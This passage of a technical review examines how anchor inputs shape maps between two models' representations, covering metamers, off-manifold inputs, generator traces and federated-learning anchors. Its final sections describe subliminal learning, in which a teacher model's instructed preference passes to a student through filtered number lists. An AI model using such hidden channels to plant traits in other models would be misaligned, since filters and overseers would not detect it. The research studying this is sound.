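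Assigning a block an arbitrary value can produce a code unlike that of any real image. Jin and colleagues therefore use a "manifold-aware intervention", named after the data manifold (the region that natural data occupy). They average the block over images with the highest values of the variable, subtract the average over images with the lowest, and call the difference vₖ. They replace zₖ with zₖ + τvₖ, where τ sets the size of the change.

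The researchers test FlexCausal on rendered scenes and photographs of faces. In one dataset, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine a shadow. One score measures how closely the blocks of the encoding follow the true variables, but it doesn't assess the counterfactual images. On a rendered dataset that the researchers made themselves, FlexCausal scored 98.9 and the older CausalVAE scored 95.6. On faces, FlexCausal scored 60.3 to CausalVAE's 57.7 with smiling as a variable, and 41.6 to 41.8 with age. The ablation study removes other components but keeps the manifold-aware step, so it doesn't show whether that step helps. A step along vₖ can leave the data manifold. Some variables in the researchers' own dataset have values in two clusters, and half a step from one cluster towards the other would land in the gap between them.

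The method's requirements are a bigger problem for rare situations. Someone must supply the causal graph and label every variable in the training images. If the graph has no arrow from the person to the other cars, the method leaves the traffic unchanged, as a minimal edit would. And if no training image shows a person on the road, the label never varies, so vₖ contains no information about people. A traffic simulator doesn't need examples of the rare scene, but its rules for how drivers react limit the quality of its counterfactuals.

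### Optimised inputs

To make an optimised anchor, a program starts with noise or a real input and uses a model's gradients to adjust it repeatedly until the model gives the desired response. A metamer, for example, is optimised to have nearly the same representation in one model as a different, natural input. One could also optimise an image to produce a large x2 in model A. This would cover the missing direction in A's space, but model B's response to the image may be unrelated to A's because the optimisation did not involve B.

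The target can also be a property of a whole dataset. Distribution matching optimises a small set of images until their average features match those of a larger set. If x₁ to xₙ are the real images of one class and s₁ to sₘ are the synthetic ones, it minimises

‖(1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(sⱼ)‖²,

where ψ is a feature extractor. Such averages nearly erase rare cases. If one frame in 10,000 shows a person, its features have a weight of 1/10,000 in the average, unless such frames have a class of their own.

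### Shared anchors in federated learning

Two older federated systems used synthetic anchors to align models during training. The earlier one, from *Virtual Homogeneity Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), was designed for clients whose data differ so much that their models drift apart. A server generates noise images with an untrained StyleGAN, an image generator, using a different kind of noise for each class. Every client receives the same images and trains on them alongside its own data. Each client's loss combines the classification loss on real images, the classification loss on noise images, and a penalty on the distance between the features of real and noise images of the same class. The server regularly averages the clients' weights into one model.

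Ten clients trained models on very unequal portions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the accuracy for each kind of extra material they shared.

| Extra material shared | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.98 |
| StyleGAN noise, with the feature penalty | 87.82 |
| StyleGAN noise, without the feature penalty | 86.50 |
| Enlarged Gaussian noise | 87.01 |
| Real photographs from Tiny-ImageNet | 84.05 |
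| Random feature vectors, no images | 85.14 |

Noise helped more than photographs, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs' classes are harder to separate. Random vectors provided about two-thirds of the full gain without any images, so much of the benefit probably comes from giving all clients the same targets. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only about 2 points, and it disappeared when clients trained longer between averaging steps.

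DeSA, a system Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no server. Its clients can have different model architectures, so they can't average their weights. Each client makes synthetic images by distribution matching, with a new random feature extractor at every iteration. By default, the clients then average their images with one another's, so the final anchors are mixtures of optimised inputs. The digit tests used 500 anchors.

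Each client minimises

L = L_CE + λ_REG L_REG + λ_KD L_KD.

L_CE is the classification loss on its own images and the anchors. The first regulariser, L_REG, aligns features. For image j in a batch of real images and anchors, with features hⱼ, it is

−(1/|Pⱼ|) Σ_{p∈Pⱼ} log[exp(hⱼ·hₚ/t) / Σ_{a≠j} exp(hⱼ·hₐ/t)],

where Pⱼ contains the other images of the same class, a runs over all other images in the batch, and t is a constant. This rewards a client for giving images of one class similar features. The researchers block gradients through the anchors' features, so the real images' features move towards them. The second regulariser, L_KD, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the client's outputs on the anchors and the average of its neighbours' outputs.

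In the digit tests, each of five clients had a different dataset and one of two architectures, and Huang and colleagues tested every model on all five datasets. DeSA's accuracy averaged 74.5%, compared with 69.7% for the best rival, which shared average features for each class. Replacing DeSA's images with StyleGAN noise lowered accuracy to 59.9%. The same replacement lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 31.0% on photographs of office objects, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 images accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

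One likely reason noise worked so much better for Tang and colleagues is that their clients also shared weights, while DeSA's clients could learn from one another only through the anchors. Using more anchors didn't reliably help DeSA either. Digit accuracy was 70.1% with 5 images per class, 74.3% with 50 and 70.5% with 200.

### Work since DeSA

Later federated systems take different approaches, partly to avoid the drawbacks of shared images. Achanta and Reed (2026), in *TallyTrain*, point out that DeSA needs computation to synthesise its anchors and depends on their quality. In TallyTrain, clients exchange only the most likely class for each shared input. If those inputs come from another distribution and have no useful labels, training on the consensus alone makes the models collapse, so Achanta and Reed gradually turn the consensus term off. *FedXDS* (2026) also avoids the computation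 and communication needed to generate and send data, by sharing information about which features matter instead.

In *Bridging Generalization Gap of Heterogeneous Federated Clients Using Generative Models*, Niu, Dong and Qin (2025) have each client generate its own synthetic images and share only the means and covariances of its features. This reduces communication, but because the clients don't have the same images, the images can't be used to pair one model's representations with another's.

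*FedQHD* (2026) is closer to fitting a map. Its clients are reinforcement-learning agents with different encoders, and its anchors are states reached by acting at random. The server averages the agents' estimates of how good each action is in those states. Each agent then uses ridge regression to fit linear weights from its own features to the averages. As with a map, the remaining error depends partly on how well the anchors cover the feature space, and random actions may seldom reach rare states.

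### Anchors for frozen models

DeSA and virtual homogeneity learning both train the models on the anchors. If two clients respond differently to a noise image, training can change both until they agree, and it can pull the features of real images towards the same place. Training on the anchor creates the correspondence, so it doesn't matter much whether one existed before. The good results with random vectors fit this explanation.

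A map between frozen models has to find a correspondence that already exists. In the original driving example, y = 2x1 + 3x2 holds for real scenes, but it need not hold for noise. Suppose a noise image gives (0.4, −0.7) in model A and 1.9 in model B. The empty-road anchors fix the weight on x1 at 2, so x1 contributes 0.8 and the x2 term must contribute the remaining 1.1. The weight on x2 is then 1.1/−0.7, or about −1.57. This map fits every anchor exactly, but for a real scene with a person on the road, (1, 1), it predicts 0.43 instead of 5. Without the noise image, the minimum-norm map predicted 2, which was closer.

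## What it means for an input to be off one model's data manifold

The noise image spoiled the map because it was unlike anything in either model's training data. Researchers call such an input off-manifold because it lies outside the data manifold, the region of input or activation space that natural data occupy. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does, and it can have far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

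A colour image 224 pixels on each side consists of 150,528 numbers. Choosing them at random almost always gives static. Street photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and they differ from one another in far fewer than 150,528 ways, such as camera angle, lighting and the positions of cars. Activations also vary in far fewer ways than the number of values they contain. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. It estimated that the models' representations of one set of small molecules vary in about 5 dimensions, and those of a more diverse set of materials in about 10. The estimates were similar for models with very different architectures.

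Nobody can write down the boundary of the region that street photographs occupy, so people judge whether an input lies outside it by how the input was made or how far it is from known data.

### Whose manifold

Whether an input is off-manifold depends on which manifold is meant. The world's manifold contains every scene a real camera could capture. A generator's manifold contains everything it can output, which may include people with three arms and exclude people lying on roads. Models A and B each have their own manifold, made up of the inputs that resemble that model's training data and the activations those inputs produce.

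Suppose model A's training data contains camera frames and simulator renderings, while model B's contains camera frames and fisheye footage. A rendering is then in distribution for A but out of distribution for B.

An input off a model's data manifold can still produce normal-looking activations. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) analyses a model whose training data all come from one domain, such as camera frames. The features that mark the domain never vary, so they carry no information about the label, and the most compact representation that suffices to predict the label omits them. Real networks don't compress this perfectly, but a model trained only on camera frames may still have no activation that separates a rendering from a photograph. Its activations could then look normal even if it responds wrongly to the person in the rendering.

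### Four cases

An anchor can be natural to both models, to A only, to B only, or to neither. In the table, anchors from recorded empty roads have already fixed the weight on x1 at 2, and one more anchor determines the weight on x2, which should be 3. The responses to unfamiliar inputs are invented. The last column gives the map's prediction for (1, 1), a real scene with a person on the road, where the true value is 5.

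| Extra anchor | Natural to | Model A | Model B | Weight on x2 | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frame of a person on the road | Both | (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Simulator rendering of that scene | A only | (1, 1) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Fisheye frame of that scene | B only | (1, 0.4) | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Random pixels | Neither | (0.4, −0.7) | 1.9 | −1.57 | 0.43 |

With the rendering, the map learns how model B responds to rendered people and applies this to real ones. With the fisheye frame, model B gives the correct output, but model A responds only weakly to the distorted figure, so the fit needs a huge weight to map A's 0.4 to B's output. The random pixels, which are the earlier noise image, teach the map a coincidence.

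An unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause an error. Model B might respond to a good rendering exactly as it would to a photograph, and the rendering would then be as useful an anchor as a recorded image. Until someone checks, though, there is less reason to expect a typical response to a rendering than to a camera frame.

An anchor can also be natural to both models but unrelated to the task, like the generic text on which Gorbett and Jana fitted their maps. The five embedding models in that test had presumably all trained on plenty of similar text, which may be why the maps transferred so well.

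When an input is natural to neither model, the two may also agree because both represent it with little information. Edamadaka and colleagues gave molecules to models that had mostly trained on materials. Nearly all the models produced representations that held little information, and that information was nearly the same in each. On global measures of similarity, the models agreed more about the molecules than about familiar materials, although they agreed less about which inputs were close neighbours. If the two driving models likewise gave every strange input almost the same representation, a map could fit strange anchors almost perfectly while learning only where to send that one point.

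### Rare inputs and unnatural inputs

A recorded frame of a person lying on the road is rare but still on the world's manifold, in a part where data are sparse. A bad rendering of the same scene, in which the body floats above the road and casts no shadow, is off the manifold, even though both images can be equally far from the training frames.

The usual tests for unfamiliar inputs cannot separate the recorded frame from the bad rendering. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes such a test as computing one statistic from the input and rejecting the input if the statistic falls below a threshold. The statistic might be an estimate of the data's density around the input, or the negative distance to the nearest training example. If the recorded frame and the bad rendering are both 4 units from the nearest training frame, any threshold on distance keeps both or rejects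 both. Density estimates have the same problem, because density is low around real accidents, which are rare. A strict threshold would reject the scenes that people make anchors to cover.

A high distance also does not mean that the model will fail. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a method for detecting outliers among a classifier's internal vectors. The results indicate that a classifier can handle data that fit its task even if they fall outside its training distribution. The researchers looked for a geometric relationship or statistic in the internal vectors that would explain this but had not found one.

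The most direct other evidence is the input's origin. A frame from a dashboard camera shows something that happened, however odd it looks. For a rendering, one can test the renderer on a common scene by rendering a recorded empty street and passing both images through the model. If their representations are 0.3 units apart, the renderer's general style explains little of the 4 units, but if they are 3.5 apart, it may explain most of the distance. To test how the renderer draws people, which an empty street can't show, one can compare a recorded pedestrian with a rendering of the same pedestrian. Each comparison has to use both models, because the gap could be 0.3 in A and 3.5 in B.

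The right output, such as braking, is weaker evidence than it seems that an input is on the model's data manifold. People can optimise an image that looks like static until the model produces the same output as it does for a photograph, and nearly the same internal state.

### How metamers are made

Such an image is a metamer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them for image and speech models by this procedure:

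1. Pass a natural image through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Create a second image of random noise and pass it through the same model.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of activations, relative to the size of the natural image's activations.
4. Compute how each pixel of the noise image affects this distance, and adjust the pixels to reduce it. The model's weights stay fixed.
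5. Repeat until the activations nearly match.

Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the model put it in the same class as the original and its activations at the chosen layer were much closer to the original's than those of two random natural inputs were to each other. All later layers also match because they compute only from the chosen layer's output.

Metamers exist because models discard information. A change to the input that leaves the representation unchanged is called an invariance. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts the independent directions in which small changes to the input have almost no effect on the representation. If the input has d coordinates and the matrix of derivatives from input to representation has rank r, there are d − r such directions. For the image above and a layer with 2,048 coordinates,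 r is at most 2,048, so there are at least 148,480 of them.

Many invariances are useful. For example, a classifier should represent a cat in much the same way whether the cat is on the left or the right of the picture. If two models discard the same information, a metamer of one is also a metamer of the other, so the interesting cases are those where the models discard different information.

### Invariances peculiar to one model

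In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On natural images, the two networks' representations had a similarity of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made metamers for one network, passed them to the other, and compared the other network's representations of the metamers with its representations of the original images. The similarity was 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. The networks put the metamers in the same class only 52% and 35% of the time, respectively.

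Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it, raised the two scores to 0.934 and 0.939. But even these networks' scores fell below 0.1 when the metamer was also optimised to make the second network's representations of it and the original differ.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image models into 16 categories. People did hardly better than chance on metamers from the last layers, although each metamer's source model classified it as accurately as the original image. Other models generally failed to classify late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across models and layers, the metamers that people found hard were also hard for other models. This suggests that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network.

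A metamer is a harmful anchor that is hard to detect. Suppose someone optimises noise until model A represents it as (1, 1), the same as a real scene with a person on the road, and model B responds to it with 0.3. The image is far off A's manifold in pixel space, but its activations at that layer are normal, so no check on them would flag it. B responds to the real scene with 5, so a map from A's representation would have to send (1, 1) to both 5 and 0.3, which no function can do. With the weight on x1 fixed at 2, least squares predicts the average, 2.65, for both inputs.

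### Recent work on metamers

Optimising against several models at once removes some of these peculiarities. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) rotated through a group of models, adjusting the image for a few steps on each. Models classified metamers from about 80% of the way through the networks with an average accuracy of 0.419, compared with below 0.2 in most of the team's earlier experiments, though the standard deviation was large, at 0.237.

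Other models could classify metamers from groups of convolutional networks, but they did poorly on metamers from groups of adversarially trained transformers, even though these looked remarkably natural. So even if an anchor looks real to a person, model B may not respond to it normally.

Metamers stay close to the original in the chosen layer, so they reveal only some of a model's invariances. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps one chosen unit's response roughly constant while pushing the image, or an earlier layer's representation of it, as far as possible from a reference. An evolutionary algorithm proposes codes for an image generator and keeps those that do best, so the method needs no gradients.

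The experiment used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with the image that excites each unit most as the reference. The new images were an average distance of 271 from their references in pixel space, considerably farther than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, yet the unit's activation fell by only 34%. These images are not metamers, because only one unit has to keep its response and the rest of the layer may change a great deal.

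Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to classify such images. When the method stretched deeper layers, people found the adversarially trained network's images harder to recognise and the standard network's images easier. Tests with other networks in place of people gave broadly similar trends, although recognition did not decline with a different form of adversarial training. So how peculiar a model's invariances seem depends on the layer, the training, and how far the search goes.

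Xu and colleagues studied metamers for graph neural networks, which process items together with the links between them. In Cora, a network of scientific papers, they replaced the papers' features with optimised ones whose cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.11. One model still gave 96% of the papers the same label. On a different dataset, they retrained six models on one another's metamers and tested them on the original data. They emphasise the differences between architectures, but the lowest accuracy was 71%, compared with 76% to 78% after training on the originals. The metamers evidently kept much of the information that the other models needed.

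Agreement on metamers doesn't guarantee agreement on ordinary inputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers after increasingly strong adversarial training. With stronger training, the classifiers agreed more often on one another's metamers but less often on ordinary images. Much of the disagreement arose in the final classification layer, and retraining that layer reduced it.

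The most recent of these experiments used images that people can classify. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers label differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such images with four classifiers, and 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority choice of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

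The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers must match each choice. None of the four did clearly better than the rest, which is more informative. Seventeen other classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Two good models can therefore respond in opposite ways to an input that comes from a generator trained on photographs and means much the same thing to most people.

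### Agreement on meaningless text

Language models show the reverse problem, agreement on inputs that mean nothing. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 model checkpoints, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They started with 750 sentences written by people and altered them by fixed rules. Take the sentence "The shop was open, and customers queued at the till":

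- A word list keeps the content words in random order, as in "till open customers shop queued".
- A pseudoword sentence keeps the grammar but replaces the content words with invented ones, as in "The shup was ovan, and custiders quoued at the tiln".
- A nonword list contains only the invented words in random order, as in "tiln ovan custiders shup quoued".

For each model, Wu and Khosla computed the distance between the representations of every pair of texts in a set. They then ranked these distances and correlated the two models' rankings. A score of 1 means both models put all the distances in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

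Natural sentences scored highest. Replacing a single noun, verb or adjective with an invented word left the score at about 0.48. Word lists scored 0.38, pseudoword sentences 0.34 and nonword lists 0.31. Orthogonal and unrestricted linear maps gave the same pattern.

So removing both meaning and grammar reduces agreement considerably, but much of it remains. Nonwords still have lengths and spellings, which models that split words in similar ways may represent similarly. The invented words also imitate the originals, so "custiders" may produce some of the same activations as "customers". Wu and Khosla didn't separate these explanations, but they conclude that shared geometry is not the same as shared interpretation.

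Meaning seems to matter even less in the earliest layers, where nonword lists scored as high as sentences or higher on another set of human-written texts.

A map fitted on nonword lists could therefore predict model B's representations of new nonword lists fairly well by capturing mostly length and spelling, and people might mistake its good score for evidence that it captures meaning. Similarly, a map between the driving models could predict B's response to noise images from their overall brightness.

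### The case for comparing models everywhere

These results suggest comparing models on inputs that are natural to both. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough, because the available data may represent the world badly and the world may change. Two models that agree on today's data could therefore disagree on tomorrow's. The paper also proposes measuring agreement across the whole input space.

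Their measure is the share of inputs that two models put in the same class, so it compares assigned classes rather than representations. The distributional version uses real test data. The geometric version draws inputs uniformly from a box that spans the range of every variable, so empty regions count as much as crowded ones. In one two-dimensional example, two classifiers each had an accuracy of 0.94 but agreed on only 45% of the space.

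Santos and colleagues also compared a pruned and an unpruned decision tree on each of 92 datasets. Agreement on test data was mostly above 0.7, while agreement across the box was most often between 0.4 and 0.7. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test data but on less than 30% of the box.

This is a reason for caution when using a map fitted on common scenes for rare ones. But agreement across the box can also mislead. In another of the paper's examples, two classifiers agreed on 95% of the space, yet their accuracies differed by 12 percentage points because many of the test cases fell in the thin strips where they disagreed.

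The box also includes combinations that cannot occur. In a table of medical records, it would include newborns 190 cm tall. The problem is far worse with images, because almost every uniform sample is static, so the score would measure how the two models classify static. For driving scenes, one could instead sample uniformly over a simulator's settings, such as the person's position, the hour and the rain. This would give rare scenes as much weight as common ones, but every sample would lie on the simulator's manifold, which may differ from model B's.

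## How a synthetic anchor can put an artefact into the map

A simulator can supply the rare scenes that recorded drives lack, but all its scenes look simulated. The shadows may be too sharp, for example, or the road too clean. A generator trace is a regularity that a generator, renderer or editor leaves in its outputs. If the trace and the rare feature always occur together in the anchors, the fit cannot separate their effects and can attribute both to the rare feature. The map then contains an artefact, a relation that comes from how the anchors were made and fails on real inputs.

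The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only the synthetic anchors vary along the rare direction.
2. All of them carry a generator trace.
3. One model responds to the trace, and the other doesn't, or responds differently.
4. The fit therefore assigns the effect of the trace to the rare feature.

### A contaminated anchor

The recorded empty roads are again (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) in model A, with values 2, 4 and 6 in model B. Someone renders a road with a person lying on it. Model A represents the rendering as (1, 1), exactly as it would the real scene. Model B also registers the person, but the renderer's sharp shadows add 4 to its coordinate, so it gives 9 instead of 5.

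The empty roads fix the weight on x1 at 2, so the weight on x2 must be 7 instead of 3. For a real scene with a person on the road, the map predicts 9, an error of 4. Without the anchor, the minimum-norm map predicted 2, an error of 3, so the anchor increased the error it was meant to reduce.

If the shadows added only 1 to model B's coordinate, the weight would be 4 and the error 1, so a slightly contaminated anchor would still be much better than none. If the shadows lowered the coordinate by 4, the weight would be −1, and the predicted value would be lower for a road with a person on it than for an empty one.

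### The error formula

Let M be the map that is correct for real inputs. On the anchors, write

Y = XM + E,

where E is whatever M fails to explain about model B's representations. Putting this into the least-squares solution gives

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(XM + E) = M + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE.

The fitted map is therefore wrong by (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE. The factor XᵀE sums the products of A's coordinates and the unexplained part over all anchors. Random noise contributes products of both signs, which tend to cancel, but a trace that appears whenever x2 does contributes the same sign every time. Multiplying by (XᵀX)⁻¹ then magnifies the result in directions where the anchors vary little.

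In the example, E is zero for the three recorded roads and 4 for the rendering. XᵀX has rows (15, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1/14, −1/14) and (−1/14, 15/14). XᵀE is (4, 4). Multiplying the inverse by XᵀE gives an error of 0 in the weight on x1 and 4 in the weight on x2, as before.

The formula also applies to faults in model A. The earlier fisheye frame was (1, 0.4) with a value of 5. The correct map predicts 3.2 for that frame, so E is 1.8, and dividing by 0.4 gives the error of 4.5 in the weight on x2.

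### Leverage

An anchor's leverage is

hᵢ = xᵢ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is its row in X. If model B's value at that anchor rose by 1, the fitted map's prediction there would rise by hᵢ. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and one can compute it before running model B at all, since it depends only on X.

The three recorded roads have leverages of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The rendering has a leverage of 1, so the fitted map reproduces model B's value for it exactly. Even if B had given 900, the residual (the difference between B's value and the map's prediction) would be 0. Predicting the rendering from the other anchors can't check its value either, because they don't determine the weight on x2.

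Adding more renderings lowers the leverage of each one without reducing the error. With n renderings at (1, 1), each has a leverage of 1/n, so a search for influential anchors would not flag any of them once n is large, but the weight on x2 is still 7. Averaging over many renderings removes random noise but not the trace, because all of them share it.

The residuals stay at zero because the trace's effect is a linear function of A's coordinates on these anchors. In general, if E = Xδ for some matrix δ, the fitted map is M + δ and fits every anchor exactly. The map also fits new renderings of people. For one at (2, 1), model B gives 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, and the map predicts 4 + 7 = 11. A test set of such renderings would give the map a perfect score. A rendered empty road would reveal the error, since model B would give 6 and the map predicts 2. But people who use a simulator to fill a gap may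 see no reason to render ordinary streets.

Ridge regression happens to help when there is a single rendering. With λ = 1, the weight on x2 is 3.45 and the prediction for (1, 1) is 5.55, because the shrinkage nearly cancels the trace. With ten renderings, it no longer does, and the weight rises to 6.11 and the prediction to 8.39.

### When the premises fail

Recorded data may contain a few examples of the rare feature. With k real frames and n renderings at (1, 1), the weight on x2 becomes 3 + 4n/(n + k). One of each gives a weight of 5 and residuals of 2 in opposite directions, which at least makes the conflict visible. One real frame and 99 renderings give a weight of 6.96, so generating anchors in bulk can outweigh the only trustworthy anchor.

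A trace is also harmless if it affects neither model's activations, or if it changes both in corresponding ways. Suppose the renderer's clean road surface raises x1 by 0.5 and model B's coordinate by 1. The anchor is then (1.5, 1) with a value of 6, which the correct map predicts exactly.

If model A represents the trace in a separate coordinate, the outcome depends on the other anchors. Let x3 be 1 for renderings and 0 for recorded frames. The rendered person is (1, 1, 1) with a value of 9, so the weights on x2 and x3 must add up to 7. The minimum-norm fit makes each weight 3.5 and predicts 5.5 for a real person. Adding a rendered empty road, (1, 0, 1) with a value of 6, would fix the weights at 3 and 4. If model A does not represent the trace, the same extra anchor reveals a misfit but cannot repair the map, because A's representation has no coordinate to which the fit could assign the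 extra 4.

Finally, a trace may not vary in proportion to the feature. If one rendering shows the person half hidden, at (1, 0.5), and the shadows still add 4, no linear map fits all the anchors, so the residuals are nonzero. The weight on x2 is even further from the correct value, at about 7.7.

### Random anchors with linear encoders

Some systems deliberately fit maps on random numbers. Data collaboration analysis, for example, lets several institutions analyse their records jointly without showing them to one another. Each institution applies its own private function to its records and to a shared set of random anchors. An analyst then compares the transformed anchors to work out how to convert between the institutions' coordinates. *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2026) justifies the procedure on the grounds that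 each participant's anchors and records pass through the same function.

This is a good justification if the functions are invertible and linear, since a single matrix then relates any two institutions' coordinates for every input. A neural network also applies one function to all its inputs, but that function is nonlinear, so a matrix that relates two networks' representations of noise may not relate their representations of photographs.

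Realistic anchors can work better than random ones even when the encoders are linear. In *Another Use of SMOTE for Interpretable Data Collaboration Analysis*, Imakura, Kihira and colleagues (2022) split datasets among four parties, each of which compressed its share by principal component analysis (a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variation). They made random anchors by drawing each column's values uniformly between its lowest and highest value. They made more realistic anchors by taking 100 public records and moving each one towards, or somewhat past, a similar record. The table gives the accuracy of the final classifiers.

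| Anchors | Income | Credit rating | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each party alone) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Built from public records | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| The private records themselves | 0.87 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

On the income data, collaborating through random anchors was worse than not collaborating. The dataset has 86 yes-or-no columns for categories, so a random anchor might have 0.4 in one column and 0.7 in another, even though the two categories are mutually exclusive. But the maps may not have caused the poor result. In this version of the method, each party trains its final classifier on the anchors, with labels from the analyst's model, so unrealistic anchors also make poor training data. On the artificial data, random anchors were clearly better than none.

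### Distillation on noise

Some of the best evidence that unnatural inputs can carry structure peculiar to one neural network comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The teacher is a small network with 13 outputs. It learns to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset using ten of them, which are scores for the digits 0 to 9. The other three are auxiliary outputs that have no assigned meaning and are not used in its training.

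The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It learns only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of random pixels, and never trains on digit images, labels or digit scores. Yet over 100 runs it classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora then looked at the gradients, which give the direction of each weight update. The student's updates on noise were almost unrelated to the updates that would have improved its digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains accumulated. When the researchers removed the component that the two updates shared, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the teacher on noise just as well as before. As with the contaminated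 map, the effect on real inputs could not be detected from the error on the training inputs.

This phenomenon is known as subliminal learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain it by following a single training step in each network. Let g(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let the matrices W_z and W_h turn them into digit scores and auxiliary outputs. Let J(x) contain the derivatives of g(x) with respect to the weights of the earlier layers. The kernel

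K(x, u) = J(x)J(u)ᵀ

measures how much a weight change that alters the activations for input u also alters them for input x.

Suppose the teacher takes one step on a real digit x, and the student then takes one step on a noise image u to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. The student's digit scores for x change by approximately

Δz ≈ −α CCᵀ∇ℓ, with C = W_z K(x, u) W_hᵀ,

where α is a positive constant and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's classification loss with respect to the digit scores. Reading from the right, Cᵀ carries the teacher's lesson about the digit into its auxiliary outputs for noise. C then carries the student's update on noise into its digit scores. For any vector v, vᵀCCᵀv = ‖Cᵀv‖², which is never negative. The step therefore can't increase the loss on x, to a first approximation, and usually lowers it.

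The two factors are transposes of each other because both networks started from the same weights. With different starting weights, the product could have either sign. In a test with 20 auxiliary outputs, students reached 75.2% when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when they did not. Noise worked better than real digit images. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the noise, which excites many directions in the network and makes K less likely to be close to zero. The formula covers only one step on one image. Over many steps, other terms appear, and the explanation relies on them averaging out.

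The student and teacher don't need to share all their initial weights. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers but kept both of its output layers the same as the teacher's initial ones. With enough auxiliary outputs, the student still learned to classify digits. Its accuracy stayed at chance when they randomised the layer that produces the digit scores. The shared output layers in effect give the two networks common coordinates, which separately trained models lack.

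Brockers and colleagues also replaced the student with a convolutional network. Independent random pixels didn't reliably activate convolutional features, so they switched to smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels are similar. A noise image that is informative for one architecture can evidently be nearly uninformative for another.

### Traces in generated text

Subliminal learning is direct evidence that a language model can leave traces in the data it generates. Li and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter kept only correctly formatted numbers. After training on them, a fresh copy of the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 91% of answers, compared with 3% for a copy trained on numbers generated without the instruction. The numbers carried a trace of the instruction that the filter didn't remove. Anchors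 that a language model writes about a rare topic may carry such traces too.

For a map, the important question is how other models respond to the trace. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small language models and counted the runs in which a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did. Between identical Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. Between Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The gap was smaller in another family, OLMo, where the probability rose by 9.6 points between identical models and by 2.5 points between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. So a shared start isn't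 necessary in language models, but the response is usually much weaker without it.

Part of the trace was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo made new lists that reproduced only these frequencies. The lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect on an identical student in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Other models might detect these frequencies, but the rest of the trace could depend on details of the teacher's weights.

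In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether such details matter by adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. If the numbers had reflected learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. The researchers take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that accidental structure in the weights carries much of the signal.

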